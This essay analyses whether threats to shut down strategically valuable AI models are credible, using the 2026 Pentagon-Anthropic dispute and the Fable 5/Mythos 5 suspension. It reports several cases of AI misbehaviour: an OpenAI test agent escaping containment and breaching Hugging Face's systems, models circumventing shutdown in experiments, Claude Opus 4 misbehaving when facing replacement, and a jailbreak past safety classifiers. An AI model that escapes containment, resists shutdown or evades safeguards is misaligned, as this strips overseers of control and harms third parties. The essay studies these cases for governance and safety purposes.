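# Strategically valuable AI models and the problem of making a shutdown hold across borders

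## What shutting down an AI model means

Shutting down an AI model means stopping its use, which can range from suspending access for a few weeks to destroying every copy. Developers routinely do it when they retire old products, and governments have begun to order it. Some writers on AI safety also treat the threat of shutdown as a way to deter a capable AI system from misbehaving, much as the threat of prison deters some people. Whether such a threat works depends on what would stop, who could start it again, and who or what would bear the loss.

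### Weights, chips and copies

A present-day AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust billions of these numbers until the model performs its tasks well. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, defines weights as the parameters that fix a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. The weights are stored as computer files. Anyone who has the files can copy them, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

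The files produce no answers until someone loads the weights onto chips, usually processors built for graphics or AI, and runs an enormous number of calculations. The number of chips needed varies widely. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) runs a version of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 27 billion weights on his laptop. The strongest systems run across many machines, so no single switch turns one off, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Serving or adapting the largest freely downloadable models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. So whoever wants to keep a model running after a shutdown needs a copy of the weights and enough chips.

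The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers use the model by sending requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them. People often call these models "open source", but Tse and colleagues point out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training process.

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit it, cut off a customer or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, notes that the developer loses all these powers over a copy once somebody has downloaded it. A developer can make a closed model downloadable later but cannot reverse that decision, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no way to recall all the copies in circulation. One open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b from the American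 developer OpenAI, had more than 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent tests. A government that shuts down a top closed model may therefore find a comparable one available for download within a year or so, even if the original stays shut down.

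A closed model is not always in one place either. Partner companies sometimes have access to the weights, and thieves can steal them or insiders leak them. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to dealing with dangerous models already in service, advises developers to manage partners' access carefully, because its remedies work only while the developer controls who can use the model.

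### Degrees of shutdown

Most of the measures that O'Brien and colleagues list fall short of shutdown. A developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests, filter dangerous outputs or forbid high-stakes uses while keeping the model in service. Their shutdown measures include taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, and destroying it along with the associated data. They also list a moratorium, under which the model may return only after an independent review. Their list covers actions by developers. When customers and governments are also involved, it helps to distinguish five degrees of shutdown.

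| Degree | What stops | The way back |
|---|---|---|
| A customer stops using the model | That customer's use; everyone else carries on | The customer resumes |
| The developer suspends the service | Access for some or all users, for a time | The developer restores access |
| A government closes its market to the model | Lawful supply in that country | The government lifts the ban |
| The developer withdraws the model everywhere | The developer's service in every country | The developer loads the stored weights again |
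| Every holder of a copy deletes the weights | The model itself | None; the developer can only train a new model |

The first four leave the weights in existence, so somebody can undo each of them. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic disabled two of its models for all customers to comply with a US government order (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), and the government had lifted the controls by the end of the month. Withdrawal can also be reversed. When Anthropic retired an older model in January 2026, it kept the weights (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) sets out Anthropic's general policy of preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it can bring old models back.

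That policy makes no exception for a model that a government wants destroyed. Deleting one of these models would therefore break the company's public promise, and the company might well contest a threat to delete it. Storing the weights also carries a risk, because a thief who copies them can run the model elsewhere.

Deletion is the only irreversible degree of shutdown, and the hardest to complete, because everyone who holds a copy must cooperate. For a closed model, that might mean the developer, its cloud suppliers and whoever keeps the backups. For a popular open-weight model, nobody knows who the holders are, so a deletion order could bind the developer and still leave the model running on thousands of machines.

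### Who or what bears the sanction

A shutdown order first affects the developer, which loses revenue and perhaps reputation, and may lose customers to competitors. The prospect of these losses gives a company reason to prevent harm, and liability law relies on that incentive. But as DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, the incentive affects the AI system only through the company's decisions about it.

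Engineers can also act on the model directly, by retraining it, taking away its tools or deleting it. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, classes these measures as engineering feedback. Like a recall of cars with bad brakes, they are not a punishment; they change what the software will do next.

An AI agent with goals of its own would be a different sort of target. An agent usually means a system that uses a model to plan and carry out many steps, with access to tools such as a web browser or a company's servers. Most agents work towards whatever goal a user assigns. But if an agent came to pursue a goal its makers had not intended, and could foresee that they might shut it down for doing so, the prospect of shutdown could deter it by changing its choice before it acted.

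An incident from July 2026 shows how easily these targets can be confused. During an internal OpenAI test, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. On DeBardeleben's reading, the agent was still working on its assigned test and was not rebelling, although it looked that way. OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced hacking and had reduced its refusals, and the containment failed. If he is right, the appropriate response is to sanction the company and repair the model, and there was no wayward goal to deter.

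The American cases of 2026 are the best evidence of how a government treats a model it values. None involved punishing a model for its own misconduct, and none ended in deletion, so they offer only indirect evidence about deterring an agent.

Legal scholars disagree about whether it is possible to deter an AI agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or liberty, so fines and prison would not deter them. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *Hard AI Crime*, are more hopeful. They imagine a trading agent that manipulates markets despite its designer's best efforts, and argue that a court could not meaningfully blame the agent but that sanctions could still deter it, because it counts them as losses. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law similarly proposes building the deterrent into the agent's decision-making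 and punishing only the humans who neglect to do so.

DeBardeleben doubts that it would be wise to give AI systems a lasting concern for themselves. He argues that most deployed systems have none, and that adding it might teach them to resist shutdown or hide their faults. This is a fair warning about design, but an agent that does not care about its own survival still has something to lose if it has a goal that it cannot pursue once it is switched off.

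### The deterrence argument

An AI agent's goal may be modest, with limits on how much it calls for or how long it lasts. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contrasts the goal of having fun tonight with that of maximising pleasure, which has no bounds in space or time. An agent with a bounded goal would gain little by seizing power over people, because it can get most of what it wants by ordinary means. The attempt would take effort and resources, and if it failed and humans shut the agent down, the agent would lose even the modest thing it could have had. As long as it expects humans to catch it and go through with the shutdown, it does better by behaving, even if it has no good will toward them.

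Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes the first half of this case with an everyday example. She would like some good romance, and taking over the universe might help, but it would be so difficult that it isn't worth considering. She grants that a takeover may be much easier for an AI, though how much easier is an unsettled empirical question. She also says that most people with evil aims do little harm because harm isn't in their interest. She thinks such incentives probably restrain a narrower range of characters when the creature is more capable.

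The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reaches a similar result without assuming modest goals. His AI cares only about making paperclips. It needs zinc, which humans own and which it can buy or steal. It buys the zinc if it expects humans to punish theft with fines, limits on its electricity or the loss of its internet access. But humans will punish theft only when doing so harms them less than tolerating it. Otherwise, the AI can predict that they won't, and it steals. A threat is credible when the threatened party expects the other side to be able and willing to carry it out. Thompson's result therefore also requires an AI that humans are strong enough to punish. He finds such threats useless against an AI that can evade any sanction, and he looks for other ways to restrain it.

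The contrary view is that the threat of shutdown itself gives the agent a reason to fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes that a misaligned agent with almost any goal does best to remove the possibility of shutdown, by confronting humans if necessary. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), thinks arguments of this kind need more support than they offer. Staying switched on may help with one of an agent's goals and still conflict with others, such as respect for human preferences, so whether the agent resists depends on what its goals are and how much each one weighs. The formal analysis also assumes a fixed chance of shutdown, whereas deterrence depends on a chance that falls when the agent behaves well. Under deterrence, an agent can avoid shutdown by giving nobody cause for it, and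 it usually sacrifices less that way than by confronting humans.

Experiments do not settle whether shutdown can deter an AI model. In one that Thorstad examines closely, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found ways to keep going in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested three leading models and eliminated the resistance by explaining how to comply. The models in these tests have since been superseded, and none of the tests used shutdown as a penalty, so the results are better evidence about the effects of confusing instructions than about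 deterrence.

Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in fictional scenarios where it faced replacement. The model argued for its continued existence, using ethical means where it could, and misbehaved when the testers left it no other option. The prospect of shutdown thus led to the misconduct that a threat of shutdown is supposed to prevent. However, deterrence requires that a model can avoid shutdown by behaving well, and Opus 4 could not. Later models may react less strongly. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026) reports that older Claude models express strong aversion to retirement and that newer ones express significantly less.

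For a threat to work, the agent must also expect humans to catch it. Axios reported that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, half of them went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitors caught only eight every time. An agent that knew those odds would take any threat less seriously.

Even if the monitoring improves and the agent's goals really are modest, two doubts about the threat remain, and both are greater the more important the model is.

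The state that orders a shutdown (the ordering state) may not want to lose the model. A model can have strategic value, meaning value to a state's armed forces, intelligence services or cyber defence beyond what it earns commercially. Shutting it down then hurts the ordering state, and in Thompson's terms a punishment that does the punisher more harm than the offence did is an empty threat. Commercial dependence already discourages shutdowns. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw models that customers rely on. Withdrawal would be harder still if the customer were a defence ministry using the model in an operation.

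The other doubt is that someone else may run the model. A firm or government abroad can shelter the model by running it, or knowingly letting it run, after another jurisdiction has shut it down. The country where this happens becomes a host state. Shelter doesn't change the ordering state's resolve, but an agent that expects to keep running elsewhere has less to lose from being shut down at home. The host may simply want a capable model at a low price, without approving of anything the model did.

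## How a government comes to depend on a model it wants to remove

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Many civilian agencies complied within days. The Department of Defense went to war in Iran the day after the order, still using Claude, and took just over seven months to comply. This is the most detailed example of a state trying to give up a model that its armed forces valued.

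The dispute between the government and Anthropic is only a partial test of the threat to shut a model down. They were arguing over contract terms, and nobody accused Claude of misconduct. The government stopped using Claude and ordered military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, but it did not tell the company to withdraw the model or delete the weights. Customers with no government work could go on using Claude.

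### How Claude reached the classified networks

Anthropic supplied Claude to the military largely through other companies. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which makes software for armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), the partners offered Claude on systems certified for classified information.

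The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the later dispute, describes how the relationship grew. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. The department's counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top-secret clearance. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to spread Anthropic's tools more widely.

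Palantir had also built Claude into the Maven Smart System, which draws on large amounts of classified data to help commanders. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven suggested and ranked targets in Iran in real time. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, described a more limited role for Claude in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, saying it worked like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to any weapon. Both descriptions can be true, because a chatbot's summary may influence the choice of a target even if the software cannot fire at it.

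Once a copy of Claude is on a military network, Anthropic has no control over it. The company gave the California district court evidence that it cannot see the department's requests or access, alter or shut down the installed model, and the government did not rebut this evidence. Anthropic could therefore limit military use only by contract.

### The threats of February 2026

The quarrel was about those limits. In autumn 2025 the department was discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. *Pentagon threatens Anthropic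 punishment* (Axios, 2026) cited a source who believed that senior officials welcomed a public fight.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said he had many other suppliers, and gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would cut the company off from the department and its contractors and designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

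The threat to cut off Anthropic for good implied that the department could do without the model, while the threat to compel delivery implied that it could not, or at least would rather not. The California district court later took the second threat as a sign that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. That threat is also some evidence that the model had strategic value, although negotiators often threaten more than they would carry out.

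Anthropic refused. In a post on the afternoon of 27 February, Trump told all agencies to stop using its technology immediately and said the government neither needed nor wanted it. But he also gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and told the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. The government was thus calling the company a danger to military systems while insisting that its product stay in them, a contradiction Anthropic pointed out in court.

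### Seven months to leave

Civilian agencies quickly stopped using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of the order, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of that week. The health department decided to switch Claude off before telling its staff to find out what depended on the model and look for alternatives.

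The military went more slowly from the start. On 5 March its chief information officer gave every part of the department until 1 September, 180 days, to remove Anthropic's products. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic tools then used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, Tech Times reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

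Officials and former insiders disagree about what happened next. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models. He said the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October a Pentagon official confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

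Former defence officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, gave the BBC a different account of Maven. According to Genbeta's summary of their account, the military used Claude for intelligence work and operations against Iran until late September, and the model remained in Maven for more than a month after Hegseth's deadline.

Outsiders have no good way to settle this. Michael was a leading figure in the dispute and had given sworn statements for the government's side. The BBC's sources, who were former officials and contractors, had less to defend but may not have seen the whole system. Both accounts would be partly right if some parts of Maven kept Claude after the main switch, but this is a guess.

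Even on Michael's figures, the department missed its 180-day deadline, which makes the disagreement less important. About a tenth of the work still ran on Claude more than a week after the deadline. Genbeta found that nobody had explained the overrun.

### What the courts decided

The litigation does not explain it either. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She struck down all three on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. But her March order expressly left the department free to move to other suppliers, so it had no duty to keep Claude.

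On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were unwilling to manage how the department obtained vital AI technology during a war, and thought the financial risk to one company was small by comparison. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

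Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. They warned that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor.

The government feared that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and ruin a military operation, which Judge Gregory Katsas called a "deeply sobering prospect" in the majority opinion (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Lin had accepted that Anthropic could not switch off an installed copy. But a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and the model can then refuse them without the developer having remote access. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some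 requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

The military worried that a model might stop working when it was needed. A government with that worry wants more control over shutdown for itself and less for others.

### The agency that took up a newer model

While most of the Defense Department was removing Claude, one of its agencies was adopting another Anthropic model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Axios reported in *Scoop*, citing two sources, that the model was being used by the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from communications and helps protect government networks. One source added that use of Mythos was spreading within the department. Axios could not establish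 how the NSA was using it, but most other organisations with access were using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

Old hardware may be part of the explanation. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* summarises a New York Times report that the intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos also ran on older chips, which reportedly made it the only quick solution for the NSA's classified networks. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved the arrangement.

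The draft contract reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the demand for "any lawful use" over which the earlier talks had failed. If the report is accurate, the White House accepted a restriction much like one the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for defending, because this time it had no substitute for the model.

The NSA took on a new product from a supplier that its parent department was calling a security risk in court. The California district court noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would seek such work from a company it considered an intolerable danger. The NSA's decision is stronger evidence that strategic value influences the government than the slow progress in Maven, where the department was late in giving up something it already had.

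The evidence is weak because it comes from anonymous sources, partly at second hand, and because the government was always divided over Anthropic. As late as September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). One part of a government may keep a model simply because it disagrees with the part that wants to ban it.

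### Where the dependence came from

Replacing the model itself was easy and took up little of the seven months. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that removing one model and installing another is simple, and the magazine estimated that it takes minutes. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks, so the government also had a willing replacement.

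Much of the work was disconnecting Claude from the software around it, which engineers had to do separately for each system. The problem also affected the department's contractors. Trade associations told the California court that their members might have to re-engineer products they sold to the government, because some contained Claude and others included work Claude had helped produce.

Any replacement also had to pass strict security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. These reviews protect the department from bad software, but they also make an already approved model harder to replace.

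Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and staff who had used Claude for months had learned which answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's errors while its replacement made different ones. The risk was greatest for the heaviest users, who had built the most elaborate routines around Claude.

The government depended on Claude because it had no approved alternative. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on classified networks. xAI became the second company approved for classified use in the same week as the ban, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Michael later admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

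A simple inequality shows how these causes combine. Let *V* be what the model is worth to the government, *R* what the best available replacement is worth, and *S* the cost of switching. Giving up the model then costs the government (*V* − *R*) + *S*. If *H* is the harm it expects from keeping the model, it has reason to go through with a shutdown only when

*H* > (*V* − *R*) + *S*.

This applies Thompson's condition for a credible punishment to a state that uses the model it threatens. At the Pentagon the main difficulty was *S*, which includes integration, approvals and retraining. At the NSA it was *R*, because the agency lacked the chips to run other suppliers' best models. A civilian office that used Claude to draft documents had no great difficulty of either kind, which helps to explain why it could stop within days.

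The inequality also shows why the result is hard to apply to a model that has misbehaved. Users would trust such a model less, so *V* would fall, and *H* might be very large. Both changes favour shutdown. But *S* depends on how quickly the model must be removed. The Pentagon could spread the work over months because Claude was performing well; Anthropic had heard only praise for its performance from government customers. A model that was deceiving its users would have to be removed immediately, even in the middle of operations, which would make *S* larger.

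### What NSPM-11 forbids

On 5 June 2026, while the removal was still unfinished, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which sets policy for AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and directly addresses the fear that a supplier might switch something off.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system used for national security without the federal government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also ensure that no company can prevent such a system from being used. They must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate the policy.

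Under the memorandum, an agency head may waive this last rule for up to a year where the relationship is necessary for national security, for instance because of "operational imperatives", and must report the waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. A waiver lets the agency keep a supplier that has broken the rules, but does not permit the supplier to disable anything. The provision for waivers shows that the White House expected to find some offending suppliers too useful to drop.

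None of this limits the government's own power to stop using a model. The memorandum calls for systems that agencies can monitor and correct. In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, takes this to mean that agencies must be able to cut a system off the moment it goes wrong. In the same month, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models under export controls, so it was still willing to use shutdown.

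Under the policy, a company that discovers one of its models has been hiding errors can stop its own service to the public, but it needs federal approval to withdraw a copy in national security use. The published text makes no exception for a developer that has found a dangerous fault. In Claude's case the contract would change nothing in practice, since Anthropic already could not reach the installed copies.

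The decision to shut down such a copy therefore belongs to the government alone. This is reasonable, because no army wants a supplier to be able to disarm it. But the developer is often well placed to notice that its model is misbehaving, while the government has the most to lose from switching it off. If the developer threatened to withdraw the model, the threat would have little effect inside a classified network unless the government was prepared to back it.

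Nguyen describes the United States as a leading customer for a technology that it cannot reproduce or easily give up. He reads the memorandum as an attempt to manage that dependence, since the government cannot outbuild the companies. His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

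### Why substitutes make a model easier to drop

Dependence delayed the Pentagon's removal of Claude but did not prevent it. The Pentagon removed the model during a war, over two clauses in a contract. A government that will accept that disruption over contract terms may well accept similar disruption over serious misconduct.

The replacements also seem to have worked. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS in October that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had reasons to report success, since Michael had fought for the change and Palantir sells Maven to the army, which made the switch.

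An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent said they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the way the department had set up GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect the models to their email. Better models alone would not have solved those problems, so the remark is weak evidence that the department missed Claude in particular.

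The department now intends to keep several suppliers. Michael said this is because the industry moves so fast that the leading model may change from month to month, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to speed up their approval of models from multiple companies. This policy should make any one model easier to drop. If a second model already has security approval and is integrated into the same software, *S* is much smaller. If the second model is also nearly as good, the gap between *V* and *R* is much smaller too. A threat to remove one model then becomes more credible, even though the government as a whole relies on AI more than before.

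The NSA's experience suggests that having several suppliers is little help if only one has a model that can do a particular job, or if the others' models will not run on the available machines. The White House has approved $9 billion for new chips, which would ease the hardware shortage if Congress provides the money. But if one developer's models became much better than the others' at some military task, the government could still be left without a real alternative.

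A replacement may also have the same fault as the original model. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI because its complaint concerned Anthropic's terms, and those companies had agreed to lawful use without Anthropic's exceptions. If the government instead objected to a model because it deceived its operators, and rival models trained in similar ways did the same, switching would not remove the danger. The government would then have to tolerate the deception or do without such models, and its experience with Claude offers little guide to which it would choose.

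## The June 2026 suspension of two leading models

The Pentagon took seven months to stop using Claude, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of service in a single evening. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, the research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using. Both models were back in service within three weeks.

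As in the Pentagon dispute, nobody accused the models of misconduct. Officials were afraid of what people might get them to do.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders through Project Glasswing, a programme that had earlier distributed Mythos Preview. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and block those that look like hacking.

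Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way past the screening, known as a jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first senior official to hear about it, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.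 The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. So from the first day, at least one official described the suspension as temporary.

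### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complied and objected the same night. It said the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It also said that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that probably no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a policy of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

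Later tests supported Anthropic on the narrow point. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter backing the company. The law professor Théodore Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that prompted the alarm was misleading (Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*).

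The officials may still have had reason to worry. The tests show only that what Amazon's researchers extracted was unremarkable, not what a more determined attacker could have extracted. Behind its safeguards, Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered the best available at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, believing it had already solved the problem. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA judged the changes inadequate and asked for more, a US official told Axios. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter, complained that Anthropic had no written standard to meet. When the regulator grounds a Boeing plane, he said, Boeing knows why and what it must do to fly again (Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the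 US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). A written standard matters for deterrence as well as fairness, because a sanction can only guide behaviour if its target knows how to avoid it.

The main fix was a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, after the return, some users complained of restricted coding tasks and censored answers to basic biology questions. Anthropic reported no retraining of the underlying model. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for official testing.

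On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American institutions. They included major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed offline (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

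### A fast stop at a low price

The speed of the shutdown and its effect on the NSA both count against the idea that governments will hesitate to stop a model they value. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two anonymous sources who said that parts of the agency had lost access to the model. These reportedly included its red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does. If the US official quoted by Axios is right, the NSA then asked for further fixes instead of pressing for a quick return.

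But the stop caused little disruption. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and hardly anyone had built anything important on it, so the switching cost *S* in the earlier inequality was close to zero. Stamos thought this was lucky. If the government had pulled Opus 4.8 instead, he said, company systems would have failed all over the world, because most firms have no tested fallback.

Good replacements were also available. Anthropic's other models kept running, and one of Defense One's sources thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions of Mythos. Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview, an earlier version, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Because *S* and the gap between the model and its replacement were both small, even a moderate fear of harm was enough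 to justify a shutdown. Claude in the Maven system was a much harder case, and the June order is little evidence that the government would have removed it any faster.

The Commerce Department issued the order at the president's direction. The NSA was reportedly not involved in the decision, though it had heard about Amazon's finding earlier. Commerce did not depend on Mythos for intelligence work, and a department that loses little from a shutdown will probably order one more readily than the agency that has to do without the model.

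The return of the models is weaker evidence than it appears that the government is reluctant to give up a valuable model permanently. Anthropic must have kept the weights, since the same models came back, and there is no sign that the government asked for their deletion. But the government did not need to ask, because the company had repaired the fault in the safeguards to officials' satisfaction. Deleting the weights would have destroyed a useful product with no benefit. Only a fault that nobody could repair would show whether the government would give up such a model permanently.

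The early return of Mythos 5 to selected users is also ambiguous. DW quotes Anthropic's description of these users as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", which fits the idea that the model came back because of its strategic value. But they were also vetted Americans, and so the least likely to pass it to a foreign military. Anthropic had originally followed the same sequence, giving Mythos to selected institutions before releasing Fable to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

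Mythos 5's skill at finding vulnerabilities made it useful to the NSA, but also made officials afraid of a foreign army getting it. That fear is a reason to restrict who can use a model, and it can lead to a very quick shutdown. It gives a government little reason to destroy the weights, because a government that expects its rivals to develop the same skill will want it for its own defence.

### Whether the government had the power

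The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018's power over emerging technologies, which his department had never used, according to an expert cited by Reuters. Other experts pointed out that customers use these models remotely, and the export regulations do not control remote access. The Commerce Department often writes privately to chip exporters about particular buyers in China. But an order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

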